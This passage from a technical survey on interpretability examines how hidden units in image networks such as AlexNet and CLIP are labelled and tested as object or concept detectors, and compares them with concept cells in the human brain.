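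The labels depend on the list of concepts. If a unit closely tracks something that isn't on the list, it gets either no label or the name of the nearest concept that is. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, has an overlap of 14.4% with airplanes, well above unit 150's score, but Bau and colleagues describe it as responding to "white ellipsoids and jets". Another unit is labelled "dog" but also responds to horses. People called a third unit a window detector, while dissection labelled it "chequered", a texture. Windows are often chequered, so both labels fit the pictures that activate the unit most. A longer list might have helped with the first two units, but "window" was already on the list for the third.

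### Automatic labels without a fixed list

Several teams have since tried to extend dissection beyond its fixed list of concepts. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any concepts and have a segmentation model outline them, even concepts the model never saw in training. They tested 512 units of a scene-trained ResNet, dividing each unit's activations into five ranges from weak to strong. In the strongest range, the average overlap was 7.9% with the model's outlines and 7.0% with human ones. In the weakest, it was 21.2% and 21.9%. These similar scores suggest that machine-made outlines are good enough for dissection, which also supports their use in the 2020 study.

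Their compositional labels join up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", as in "cat or dog, and white". For the GoogLeNet unit that responds to dogs and horses, such a label could be more accurate than "dog". Allowing more concepts also makes a high score easier to reach, because the best label of up to three concepts can never score lower than the best single one. Even so, with human outlines only about 18% of a unit's strongest activity fell inside the region its label described, so the label leaves most of the unit's behaviour unexplained, including most of its strongest responses.

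There are far too many combinations of concepts to test one by one, so earlier programs built labels step by step and kept only the few best candidates at each step. This can discard a concept that scores poorly alone but well in combination. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) calculate an upper limit on the score a partial label could still reach, and discard it only when it can't lead to the best label. They found that where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the labels from earlier searches weren't the best available. Their method guarantees the best label only among those that can be built from the given concepts in the permitted ways.

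Other methods don't use outlines. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a label for a unit, an image generator makes five pictures from that label, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the label's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another label, usually for ten rounds. For one unit, the starting list suggested "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On average, 25% of the winning labels weren't on the starting list of ImageNet classes. The method also works on transformers, but it uses one activation per picture, so its labels don't indicate where in the picture the unit responds.

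### Testing the labels

Because there are many ways to produce labels, researchers also need a way to tell which are right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures that others had used for this. In their example, a unit that fires for pets is tested on six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires for the dogs and the cat. If raters see only those three pictures, "animal" fits as well as "pet". The overlap score, applied here to whole pictures, is higher for "pet" (3 / 3) than for "animal" (3 / 6) or "dog" (2 / 3).

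Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took the correct label for a unit and randomly deleted half of its positive cases, which imitates a label that is too specific, or randomly added as many again, which imitates one that is too general. A sound measure should drop both times. Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests, and overlap was one of them. Rating only the top pictures never detected a label that was too general. (Oikarinen and colleagues call that measure "recall" because they treat the label as predicting the unit's activity. With the unit as the predictor of the object, the same quantity is precision.)

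The result counts against the 2014 labels and the 2017 human check of the dissection labels, since both relied on top pictures. It supports using overlap to choose between labels for the same unit, but doesn't show how high the overlap must be for the best label to be a good one. For units whose function was already known, such as output units, correlation between activation and the presence of the concept identified the right label more reliably than overlap did. One likely reason is that correlation uses the full range of activations, while overlap reduces them to active or inactive.

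The newest labels, from LINE, score well on generated pictures but poorly on correlation. A picture generated from the label excites the unit more than a reference picture does about 95% of the time, but this measure is among those that fail the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured, on real photographs, the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the label fits the photograph according to a separate model. The average was about 0.05. This was higher than for the three rival methods, and the team concludes that the labels match the full range of the units' activity. But a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in activation, so it supports that conclusion only weakly. The correlation may be low partly because most labels apply to very few photographs, or because the separate model judges the fit badly.

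Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried a more direct test, which recovers some of the location information their labels lack. They used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene in place. When they erased a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding unit's activation fell almost to zero. This shows that the activation depends on what was there, whereas an overlap score shows only that the activation and the object are in the same place. The team shows only selected examples, however. The editing model also sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves visible flaws, so when a unit's activation changes unexpectedly, it can be hard to tell whether the label or the edit is at fault.

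## Hits, misses and false alarms: whether selective units detect objects

A unit that responds in the right part of the picture can still miss most pictures of the object, or respond just as strongly to thousands of pictures without it. Gale and colleagues measured both kinds of error in AlexNet and compared them with the scores other researchers had used to classify units as selective.

They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of more than 5,000 hidden units. This selection favours the units because it leaves out the photographs that were hardest for AlexNet. The whole network makes no mistakes on the remaining photographs, so any errors come from relying on a single unit.

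### One butterfly unit, five scores

Unit 1199 (fc6.1199) in the first of AlexNet's two 4,096-unit layers looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies. The test includes 1,241 photographs of Monarchs.

Gale and colleagues adapted their precision score from the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. They took the 60 photographs that activated a unit most and calculated the share from the most common class:

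precision = photographs of that class in the top 60 / 60

For fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 show Monarchs, so its precision is .98. Gale and colleagues take .75 as the 2014 study's standard for an object detector, which this unit easily meets. (Unlike the 2014 score, this one counts ImageNet classes, so a unit for dogs in general could score badly if its top 60 included many breeds.)

Class-conditional mean selectivity compares averages. It comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience:

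selectivity = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

μ_A is the unit's average activation for class A, and μ_¬A is its average for everything else. The score is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit responds only to class A. The butterfly unit scores .92. Its average for Monarchs is 39.2, which implies an average of about 1.6 for other photographs.

Recall at perfect precision is much stricter, because it allows no false alarms:

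recall at perfect precision = photographs of the class that outrank every other photograph / all photographs of the class

One of the butterfly unit's top 60 photographs does not show a Monarch, so at most 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs can outrank it, which puts the unit's score below .05. The highest score in the network is .08, for fc7.255, another Monarch unit. That score means that at least one photograph of something else activates fc7.255 more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs do.

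A unit that scores 1 on this measure meets the localist standard: every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does. Gale and colleagues call such a unit a "grandmother cell" and found none in AlexNet.

The fifth score combines recall with specificity, which is the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Gale and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest informedness, which was .82 for fc6.1199. Informedness is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so .82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 85.6% for the airplane unit found by network dissection.

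So the same unit looks excellent on three measures and nearly useless on the other two, because its activations for Monarch photographs cover its whole range, from 0 to 95. Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, 59 are Monarchs, but those are only 5% of all the Monarch photographs, and another 72 don't activate it at all.

### Selectivity scores that disagree

Across all the units Gale and colleagues tested, precision, mean selectivity, informedness and recall at 95% precision agreed only weakly, with correlations between pairs of measures ranging from .09 to .38. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, also found disagreement when they applied four measures of face selectivity to another network, a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. Counting each position in a map separately, up to 20% of responses were face-selective by one measure, but never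 more than 3% by the other three.

Mean selectivity is especially easy to misread. In AlexNet's second 4,096-unit layer, Gale and colleagues tested 2,239 units, and 1,487 of them scored above .9. The highest-scoring unit in that layer reached .94, but only 11 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly showed the class it was scored for. Scores can be this high because a typical unit has zero activation for most photographs, so its average activation for photographs outside the class is tiny. A hypothetical unit that responded to only one photograph would get a perfect score for that photograph's class.

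A high score for one class also doesn't rule out a similar score for another. Unit fc7.0 scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among the photographs that activated it most strongly was orangutan. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out the opposite problem in *Selectivity considered harmful*, that a unit with some information about many classes would get a low score.

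### Why almost every alarm is false

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs that activate the butterfly unit above its best threshold, the one that maximises informedness, don't show Monarchs. The figure is the same for unit 3290, another Monarch unit, which had the highest informedness in the study at .91. For every unit they tested, at least 96% of the photographs above the threshold were false alarms.

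These figures reflect the rarity of Monarchs as well as the quality of the units. Only one photograph in about 580 shows a Monarch. If *r* is a unit's recall, *s* its specificity and *b* the share of pictures that show the object, then

precision = rb / (rb + (1 − s)(1 − b))

Suppose a unit has 95% recall and 95% specificity. It fires for about 1,180 of the 1,241 Monarchs, but also for 5% of the other 720,295 photographs, or about 36,000. Nearly 97% of its alarms are false. The same unit would look very different with another mix of pictures:

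| Share of pictures that show the object | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 35%, as in the 2012 face and cat tests | 91% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.17%, as with the Monarchs | 3% |

The 99% figure is also slightly too high to fit the other results. A unit with an informedness of .91 can fire for at most 9% of the other photographs, or about 65,000. If it fired for that many and for every Monarch, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

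The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall, which is about 12 Monarchs, and a percentage point of specificity, which is about 7,200 other photographs. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the score as long as it adds fewer than about 580 false alarms for each additional Monarch detected. Someone who wanted to avoid false alarms would not use this score to choose a threshold.

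Oikarinen and colleagues found that most measures that fail their tests do so because they handle rare concepts badly. Balanced accuracy is one of them, and the butterfly unit shows why. If someone randomly relabelled half the Monarchs as "not Monarch", the unit's informedness would fall by less than .001, because the 620 wrong labels would disappear among 720,000 other photographs. A better measure for rare objects is the F1 score, which passed both tests:

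F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high at the same threshold. For fc6.1199, F1 is about .09 at the threshold that admits 60 photographs. At the threshold that maximises informedness, it is about .02, based on Gale and colleagues' figures.

The rarity of Monarchs doesn't make the unit's false alarms irrelevant, because AlexNet has to choose among 1,000 classes and each one really is rare in its task. A network that answered "Monarch" whenever this unit fired would nearly always be wrong. But AlexNet doesn't rely on one unit, and even a poor detector can supply useful evidence. When a unit with 95% recall and 95% specificity fires, the odds that the picture shows a Monarch rise by a factor of 19. If three such units made independent errors and all fired, the odds would go from 580 to 1 against to about 12 to 1 in favour.

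### Synthesised images and bus units

In Gale and colleagues' test with synthesised images, volunteers rarely agreed that the images for a hidden unit showed an object. Even when they did, the object they named often didn't match the photographs that activated the unit. In the last convolutional layer, it matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% of the time, compared with 95% for output units. For one unit, volunteers saw dogs in the images and the top photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

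A recognisable synthesised image is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects the object. The lack of one is weak evidence that it doesn't, since about four in ten output units had no recognisable image either.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, which gave them 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. For each of three networks, they looked closely at the unit with the highest overlap score for buses:

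| Network and training photographs | Overlap score | Average activation, buses / others | Buses in the 100 strongest photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 11% | 72.5 / 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 17% | 41.0 / 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 15% | 157.6 / 15.2 | 53 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, but none comes close to the .75 standard for precision. None of the 100 photographs that most strongly activate the unit in the first row shows a bus. Another unit in the same network has a lower overlap score, 8%, but 58 of its top 100 photographs show buses, the most for any bus unit in the three networks. So a unit's overlap with buses in one set of pictures poorly predicted whether it would pick out bus photographs in another.

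These results are less bleak given how rare buses are. A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so a unit with 53 in its top 100 is picking up something closely related to buses. Some of the false alarms may be correct, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and a street scene labelled as something else can contain a bus. Missing labels are unlikely to explain the unit with no buses in its top 100, since photographs labelled as buses should have activated it strongly too.

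### Grandmother cells in small recurrent networks

Bowers, a co-author of the AlexNet study, had earlier found units that met the localist standard in small recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one item at a time and feed the hidden layer's activations back into it at the next step, so the hidden layer can hold information about several items at once.

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of made-up three-letter words. They then presented all 1,000 possible words one at a time, including 700 not used in training. Unit 18's activation was near 1 for words containing "k" and near 0 for all others.

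The team scored each unit by the gap between its weakest response to a word with a given letter and its strongest response to a word without it. Unit 18 scored .73, and 14 of the 30 letters had a unit with a gap above .5. Units with even a small gap appeared only after training on lists from a 300-word vocabulary, not after training on single words or on lists from a 30-word vocabulary.

*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) had attributed such units to a problem called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network has four units, one each for triangles, squares, the top of the picture and the bottom. All four are active whether the triangle is above the square or below it, so their activity doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. Words in a list can blend similarly when they share units, and a separate unit for each letter reduces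 the ambiguity. AlexNet processes one picture at a time, so it doesn't have this problem, and Gale and colleagues suggest that this may be why it has no localist units. They add that the small size of the recurrent networks could explain the difference instead.

*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) casts doubt on the explanation. Martin, another co-author of the AlexNet study, tried to reproduce the 2014 results and found no units with a gap above .5. Longer lists didn't produce more selective units, and a larger vocabulary produced fewer. A more powerful kind of recurrent network recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, compared with about 20% for the original networks, but none of its units cleanly separated words with a given letter from the rest.

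Martin couldn't match the original training procedure exactly, because networks with the most similar settings failed to learn the task. The failed replication shows that a network can remember several words without the original units, but because of the difference in training, it doesn't show that those units were a mistake. Martin also found a unit with a gap of almost .5 for one word in an untrained network. That network had large random starting weights like those in the 2014 study, so the choice of starting weights may account for some of the selectivity.

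Even where such units do form, their task is easier than detecting objects in photographs. In the 2015 study, every letter had its own input unit, so "k" was represented the same way in every word. A hidden unit could come close to detecting "k" with one strong weight from that input. Photographs of Monarchs have no pixel or group of pixels in common. The results from recurrent networks show that the localist standard is attainable, but not that it is reasonable for photographs.

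### How much the word "detector" should require

fc6.1199 is a Monarch detector under the 2014 precision standard but not under the localist standard, which no other hidden unit in the study meets either. Neither standard is satisfactory. The precision standard doesn't count the 95% of Monarchs outside the top 60, and under the localist standard one odd or mislabelled photograph in 720,000 can disqualify a unit.

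Gale and colleagues discuss a moderate standard that avoids both problems. It requires some threshold at which a unit's hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. This is still hard to meet when the object is rare. A unit that fires for just over half the Monarchs must fire for fewer than about one in 1,160 of the other photographs. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors, but their scores mostly describe the extremes, where a unit either misses most of the Monarchs or fires for tens of thousands of other photographs. They don't give the butterfly unit's precision at a threshold where it fires for half the Monarchs, which is needed to apply the moderate standard. The VGG-16 bus unit would have to fire for at least 151 of the 300 buses, with fewer false alarms than hits. Its top 100 responses already include 47 false alarms, so it would have to maintain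 its precision well beyond its strongest responses, where precision usually falls.

Whether a unit counts as a detector also depends on how many of the pictures show the object. If half of them showed Monarchs, any unit with an informedness of .82 would easily pass the moderate standard, with recall of at least 82% and false alarms on at most 18% of the other pictures. A claim that a unit detects an object should specify the mix of pictures and report precision and recall at the same threshold. If the claim is about the unit's role in AlexNet, the mix should be close to ImageNet's, where Monarchs are rare. On that mix, the evidence shows that fc6.1199 is strongly selective for Monarchs, but not that it detects them.

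## Responding to photos, drawings and written names: the multimodal neurons of CLIP

The Monarch units in AlexNet could be selective because they detect a pattern of orange patches and black veins, which most photographs of Monarchs contain. But a shared texture, colour or outline can't explain why a unit responds to a photograph of a woman, a pencil sketch of her and her name in print, because the three have almost no visual features in common. The photograph has skin tones and shading, the sketch has only lines, and the name is a row of letters.

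Invariance across formats seems to be better evidence than selectivity that a unit responds to the subject itself. But the unit might instead combine several features that look nothing alike, such as a face, a costume and a string of letters, because they tended to occur together in training.

### Neurons for one person in the human brain

Neuroscientists reported such responses in people long before anyone reported them in CLIP. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures made a unit fire,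 and in a later session showed three to eight different views of the same subjects. (A unit here is either one neuron or a few neurons whose signals the team couldn't separate.)

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to 2.8% of the pictures they were shown. To measure invariance, the team calculated how well a unit's firing separated pictures of one subject from all the others. The score is the probability that a random picture of the subject excites the unit more than a random picture of something else, so 0.5 means no preference and 1 means perfect separation. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this criterion, 38 of them for a particular person.

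One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters "Halle Berry", with a score of 0.99. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had played, but not to other pictures of Catwoman, so the costume alone didn't explain the response. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

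The team tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a subject and its name but to no other name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that 86 (27%) of the 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture also responded to the written name. They reserve the term "concept cells" for units that respond to both. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Niediek and colleagues excluded units that responded to several pictures. The invariance can also extend to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word.

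The most famous unit of 2005 seems to meet the localist standard, which no hidden unit in AlexNet met. It fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston by herself and scored 1.00, which means each of them excited it more than any of the 80 other pictures did. However, those 80 included photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, so the unit missed some pictures of Aniston if those count. Eighty pictures are also too few to rule out false alarms, because a unit that fired for 3.7% of all other pictures would still have about a 5% chance of firing for none of the 80.

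Quian Quiroga and his colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. In 2005 they pointed out that some of their units responded to more than one person and that a half-hour session covers a tiny part of what a patient could see. They added that if a neuron responded to only one thing, their roughly 90 pictures would have been very unlikely to include it. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues again called the grandmother-cell interpretation unlikely in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

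A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, however, argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, since researchers define both as responding across formats and can assign a meaning to the activity of a single cell. *An extension of the localist representation theory* also counts concept cells as grandmother cells. One of its examples is a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Whether this neuron qualifies depends on whether a grandmother cell must respond to only one person or just respond most strongly to that person, so part of the dispute is about the definition.

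### The Spider-Man neuron and how researchers examined it

Goh and colleagues present the neurons they found in CLIP as counterparts of these human cells. Their main example is neuron 244 in the last convolutional layer on the image side of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, spiders and spider-themed icons, and a picture of the word "spider". They compare it with a unit from InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

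The team used three main kinds of evidence. The first was the set of pictures that excited a neuron most, which is how Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man neuron. The second was synthesised images, made by a search much like the one that produced the 2012 picture of a cat's face. The third was a list of English words, each shown to the image side as a picture of the printed word.

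Synthesised images are hard to make for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the search tends to mix them together or to show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the search toward a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the theme from the activations of an earlier layer, then searched for an image x that made this quantity large:

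f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and f calculates the neuron's activation from them. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives the effect that a small change in each earlier activation would have on the neuron, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and w holds the theme classifier's weights. The second term is large when the features that excite the neuron are also typical of the theme. The researchers choose the theme, so the appearance of a face in the result is not evidence that the neuron prefers faces. The evidence is in whose face it is.

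Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer to estimate how many make sense to people. They classified 76% as interpretable and 18% as polysemantic, though with recognisable parts, and could not interpret the other 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. Even 64% is far above what Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet, where most volunteers agreed on an object for only 3–4% of hidden units. But the two studies used different methods as well as different networks. Goh and colleagues judged the neurons themselves using several kinds of evidence, while the volunteers saw only synthesised images. An interpretable neuron also needn't correspond to an object. Some of CLIP's respond to art styles, and one responds to words ending in "-ing".

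The 76% also doesn't measure how many neurons respond alike to photographs, drawings and words. The team gives many examples of such neurons, including a yellow neuron that responds to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", but no overall count. It also doesn't give neuron 244 a score like the Halle Berry unit's 0.99. The team supports the neuron's invariance with examples from each format, but doesn't report how often it misses Spider-Man or fires for something else.

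### The Trump neuron at every level of activation

The pictures and words that activate a neuron most strongly, and the images synthesised to activate it, show only the top of its range. Goh and colleagues therefore also studied a few neurons across their full range of activation, most thoroughly one that responds to Donald Trump. He is the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

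"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a test of a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump. The researchers divided the neuron's range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal steps and collected the same number of pictures at each step, about 650 in all. To fill the extreme steps, they had to search through millions of pictures. A member of the team sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to slogans such as "Make America Great Again" on hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

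"Related to Trump" is broader than "shows Trump", so the 90% doesn't measure how well the neuron detects the man himself. The sample also has equal numbers of pictures from every activation step, although pictures become much rarer as activation rises. If the 90% is an unweighted share of the sampled pictures, it gives extra weight to the strongest responses, where precision is usually highest.

As Goh and colleagues point out, graphs of this kind show precision but not recall. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 pictures in a collection of a million are related to Trump. The neuron rises above 30 standard deviations for 300 of them and for 20 other pictures, so its precision at that level is 94%. Its recall is only 30%, because it stays near zero for the other 700, as it does for 900,000 unrelated pictures. A researcher who samples 50 pictures from the step near zero can expect to find 0.04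 pictures related to Trump, so the graph would almost certainly show none of the 700 misses.

Measuring recall requires starting from pictures of the person. The team did this on a small scale by searching the internet for photographs of 11 people, including Trump, Pence, Hillary Clinton and Steve Jobs, "giving a speech at a microphone". They removed photographs without a clear view of the face and recorded the median activation for each person. This gives some idea of how reliably the neuron responds to Trump, but only in clear photographs of one kind of scene. It can't show how often the neuron fails to respond to him in a crowd or in a newspaper cartoon.

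AlexNet's units output zero for anything they don't respond to, but the team recorded this neuron's sum before ReLU removed the negative values, which are informative. The pictures with the most negative values included Martin Luther King Jr, rainbow flags, the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, and the video game Fortnite. The sample had only four pictures related to black or gay rights, so the team took the top ten search results for each subject and confirmed that they reliably pushed the neuron below zero. If the neuron only signalled Trump's presence, a rainbow flag should affect it no more than a picture of a teapot.

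### A person or everything associated with the person

We can interpret the neuron's responses to Pence and the rainbow flags in two ways. The neuron may represent Trump, in which case its response to Pence is a weak false alarm. Or it may represent a topic to which Trump, Pence, the slogans and the hats belong to different degrees.

The photographs of people at microphones help to decide between the two readings. If the neuron represented Trump alone, a blurred picture that might show him could reasonably produce a moderate activation, but a clear photograph of Pence's face should not, because the person is obviously not Trump. The neuron does respond to Pence, as the topic reading predicts.

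Goh and colleagues prefer the topic reading. They compare the neurons to features of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for related words. They describe person neurons as a landscape of associations, with the person "as simply the tallest peak". They warn against the term "concept neurons" for the same reason. They also argue that "grandmother neuron" fits poorly, because many neuroscientists take it to mean a cell without such associations.

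Other neurons also respond to things related to their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, a morning neuron to breakfast, and a Hitler neuron to German food. Neuron 244's response to spiders would be a mistake if it represented Spider-Man himself, but spiders fit a topic that includes him. The team also compared whole lists of activations for pictures of words. In a standard word embedding, the nearest neighbours of "France" are countries such as Austria and Belgium. On CLIP's image side, they include "French", "Paris" and "Notre", which are associated with France but aren't countries.

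*Sparse CLIP* (2026) found a similar case in a modified version of CLIP. The model's "British" feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are mainly city names. The label "British" fits all of these only if it refers to a topic.

However, a neuron may respond to different topics at different activation strengths. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for what they call the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. It responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength activations, which are much more common, were mostly for people of African descent, so a label based only on the pictures that activate it most would miss them. The team suggests that a person's appearance is weaker evidence about a region than a flag,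 but flags are rare and appearance is present in every picture of people.

Human concept cells also respond to associated things, so such responses alone don't distinguish them from CLIP's neurons. De Falco, Ison and colleagues asked patients how closely they related the people and places in the pictures, and also estimated the associations from web searches (*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, 2016). When a neuron responded to more than one picture, the people or places shown were usually related. One neuron fired for three of a patient's relatives and for two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those relatives. Visual similarity between the pictures did not explain the results.

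The human cells may respond to fewer associated subjects than CLIP's neurons do. In the study by De Falco and colleagues, a neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of also responding to a second if the subjects were closely associated, and about a 1% chance if they were not. A typical cell therefore responded to almost none of the close associates of its preferred subject, which fits poorly with the idea that the cell represents a topic. But De Falco and colleagues counted only clear responses, whereas Goh and colleagues recorded every degree of activation. Applying a similar threshold to CLIP's Trump neuron would remove many of its weaker associations.

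Concept cells can also fire without any picture. When patients in the study by Niediek and colleagues recalled a story from memory, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared. Neurons on CLIP's image side can't do this, because their activations depend only on the input picture.

### Whether the name is a cue like any other

A photograph of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" look nothing alike, but people write similar captions for them. CLIP's training pushes the image side to give similar outputs for pictures with similar captions, whatever the pictures look like. A neuron that responds to a costume, a drawing and a word is one way to do this. Goh and colleagues accept that CLIP's abstract features may be a natural result of matching pictures with text. They also examined a version of CLIP that had learned to predict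 captions word by word, and its features looked much the same.

A written word can be an especially easy cue for matching a picture to its caption, because captions often repeat text visible in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-reading program on almost 2 billion pictures in LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned pictures. About 55% contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words. A network can match such pairs by reading the word alone.

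They then painted over the repeated words and measured how well OpenAI's CLIP matched the pictures to their captions. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.299, below the 0.322 for pictures that had never contained text. Painting over randomly chosen areas barely changed it (0.334), so damage to the picture can't explain the drop. They also trained new CLIP models on picture-caption pairs with many repeated words. These models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to do ordinary image tasks.

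Such captions may be overrepresented in LAION-2B, because its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that matched poorly, and CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain the words of their captions. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI assembled CLIP's own training data by searching for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI has never released this collection, so outsiders can't count how many of its pictures of Spider-Man also contain his name.

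CLIP's reading ability has the gaps one would expect if it came from captions. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP reads best when words are typed onto a picture. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it did worse than a simple classifier that uses the raw pixels. Goh and colleagues found that a "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci" and "Danke", but they found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing instead activates the neurons for the matching region. The team had expected little ability in other languages because the training data was meant to be in English.

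So the name seems to be a learned cue, like the costume. Some neurons even group things by spelling, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Because CLIP relies on text, people can make it misclassify an object by writing another object's name on it.

People, like CLIP, have to learn names. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the invariant responses in their patients came from experiencing different pictures and words in association with the same person. But a neuron could respond to photographs, drawings and a name by learning a separate cue for each, which limits what we can conclude from invariance. Goh and colleagues similarly describe CLIP's multimodal neurons as extreme examples of "multi-faceted neurons", which respond to several distinct cases.

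A stricter test would use new images that separate the subject from its cues, as the pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman did for one human unit. An equivalent test for neuron 244 would compare its responses to Peter Parker and an unrelated person, both in ordinary clothes, and to a spider and an insect of similar shape. Without such comparisons, its response to the word "spider" is as much evidence that it detects a topic as that it detects a character.

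### Similar units in other models

CLIP was trained on pictures and captions together. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for multimodal neurons in a system whose image and language parts were trained separately. The system combines BEIT, an image network trained without any text, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single layer between them, the only part trained on captioned pictures, converts BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, which then writes a caption.

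For each picture, the team estimated how much every unit in GPT-J contributed to the first noun in the caption. They multiplied the unit's activation by the effect a small change in it would have on the noun's score. They could also use a unit's output weights to calculate which words it makes more likely. Unit 2019 in layer 14 is active on the parts of a picture that show horses, and it raises the probability of "horses", "racing" and "ponies". These words, too, look more like a topic than a single object. Before it entered GPT-J's layers, the converted picture resembled the words for its contents no more than random input did, so the translation from picture to word takes place inside the language model.

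Ablating up to 6,400 of the top-scoring units reduced the noun's probability by 80% on average, while ablating as many random units from the same layers had little effect. The units therefore matter jointly, but 6,400 is about 1.4% of the roughly 459,000 units of this type in GPT-J, so the result is weak evidence about any single unit. The team also chose the units using a score that approximates the effect of ablation, which makes a large effect less surprising. These units are also "multimodal" in a different sense, since they turn pictures into related words, whereas the Spider-Man neuron responds to a picture of a word.

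*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It gives each feature one label based on pictures and another based on text, and counts the feature as multimodal only if two separate models both rate the labels as nearly equivalent. A feature that responded to pictures of one thing and words for another would fail.

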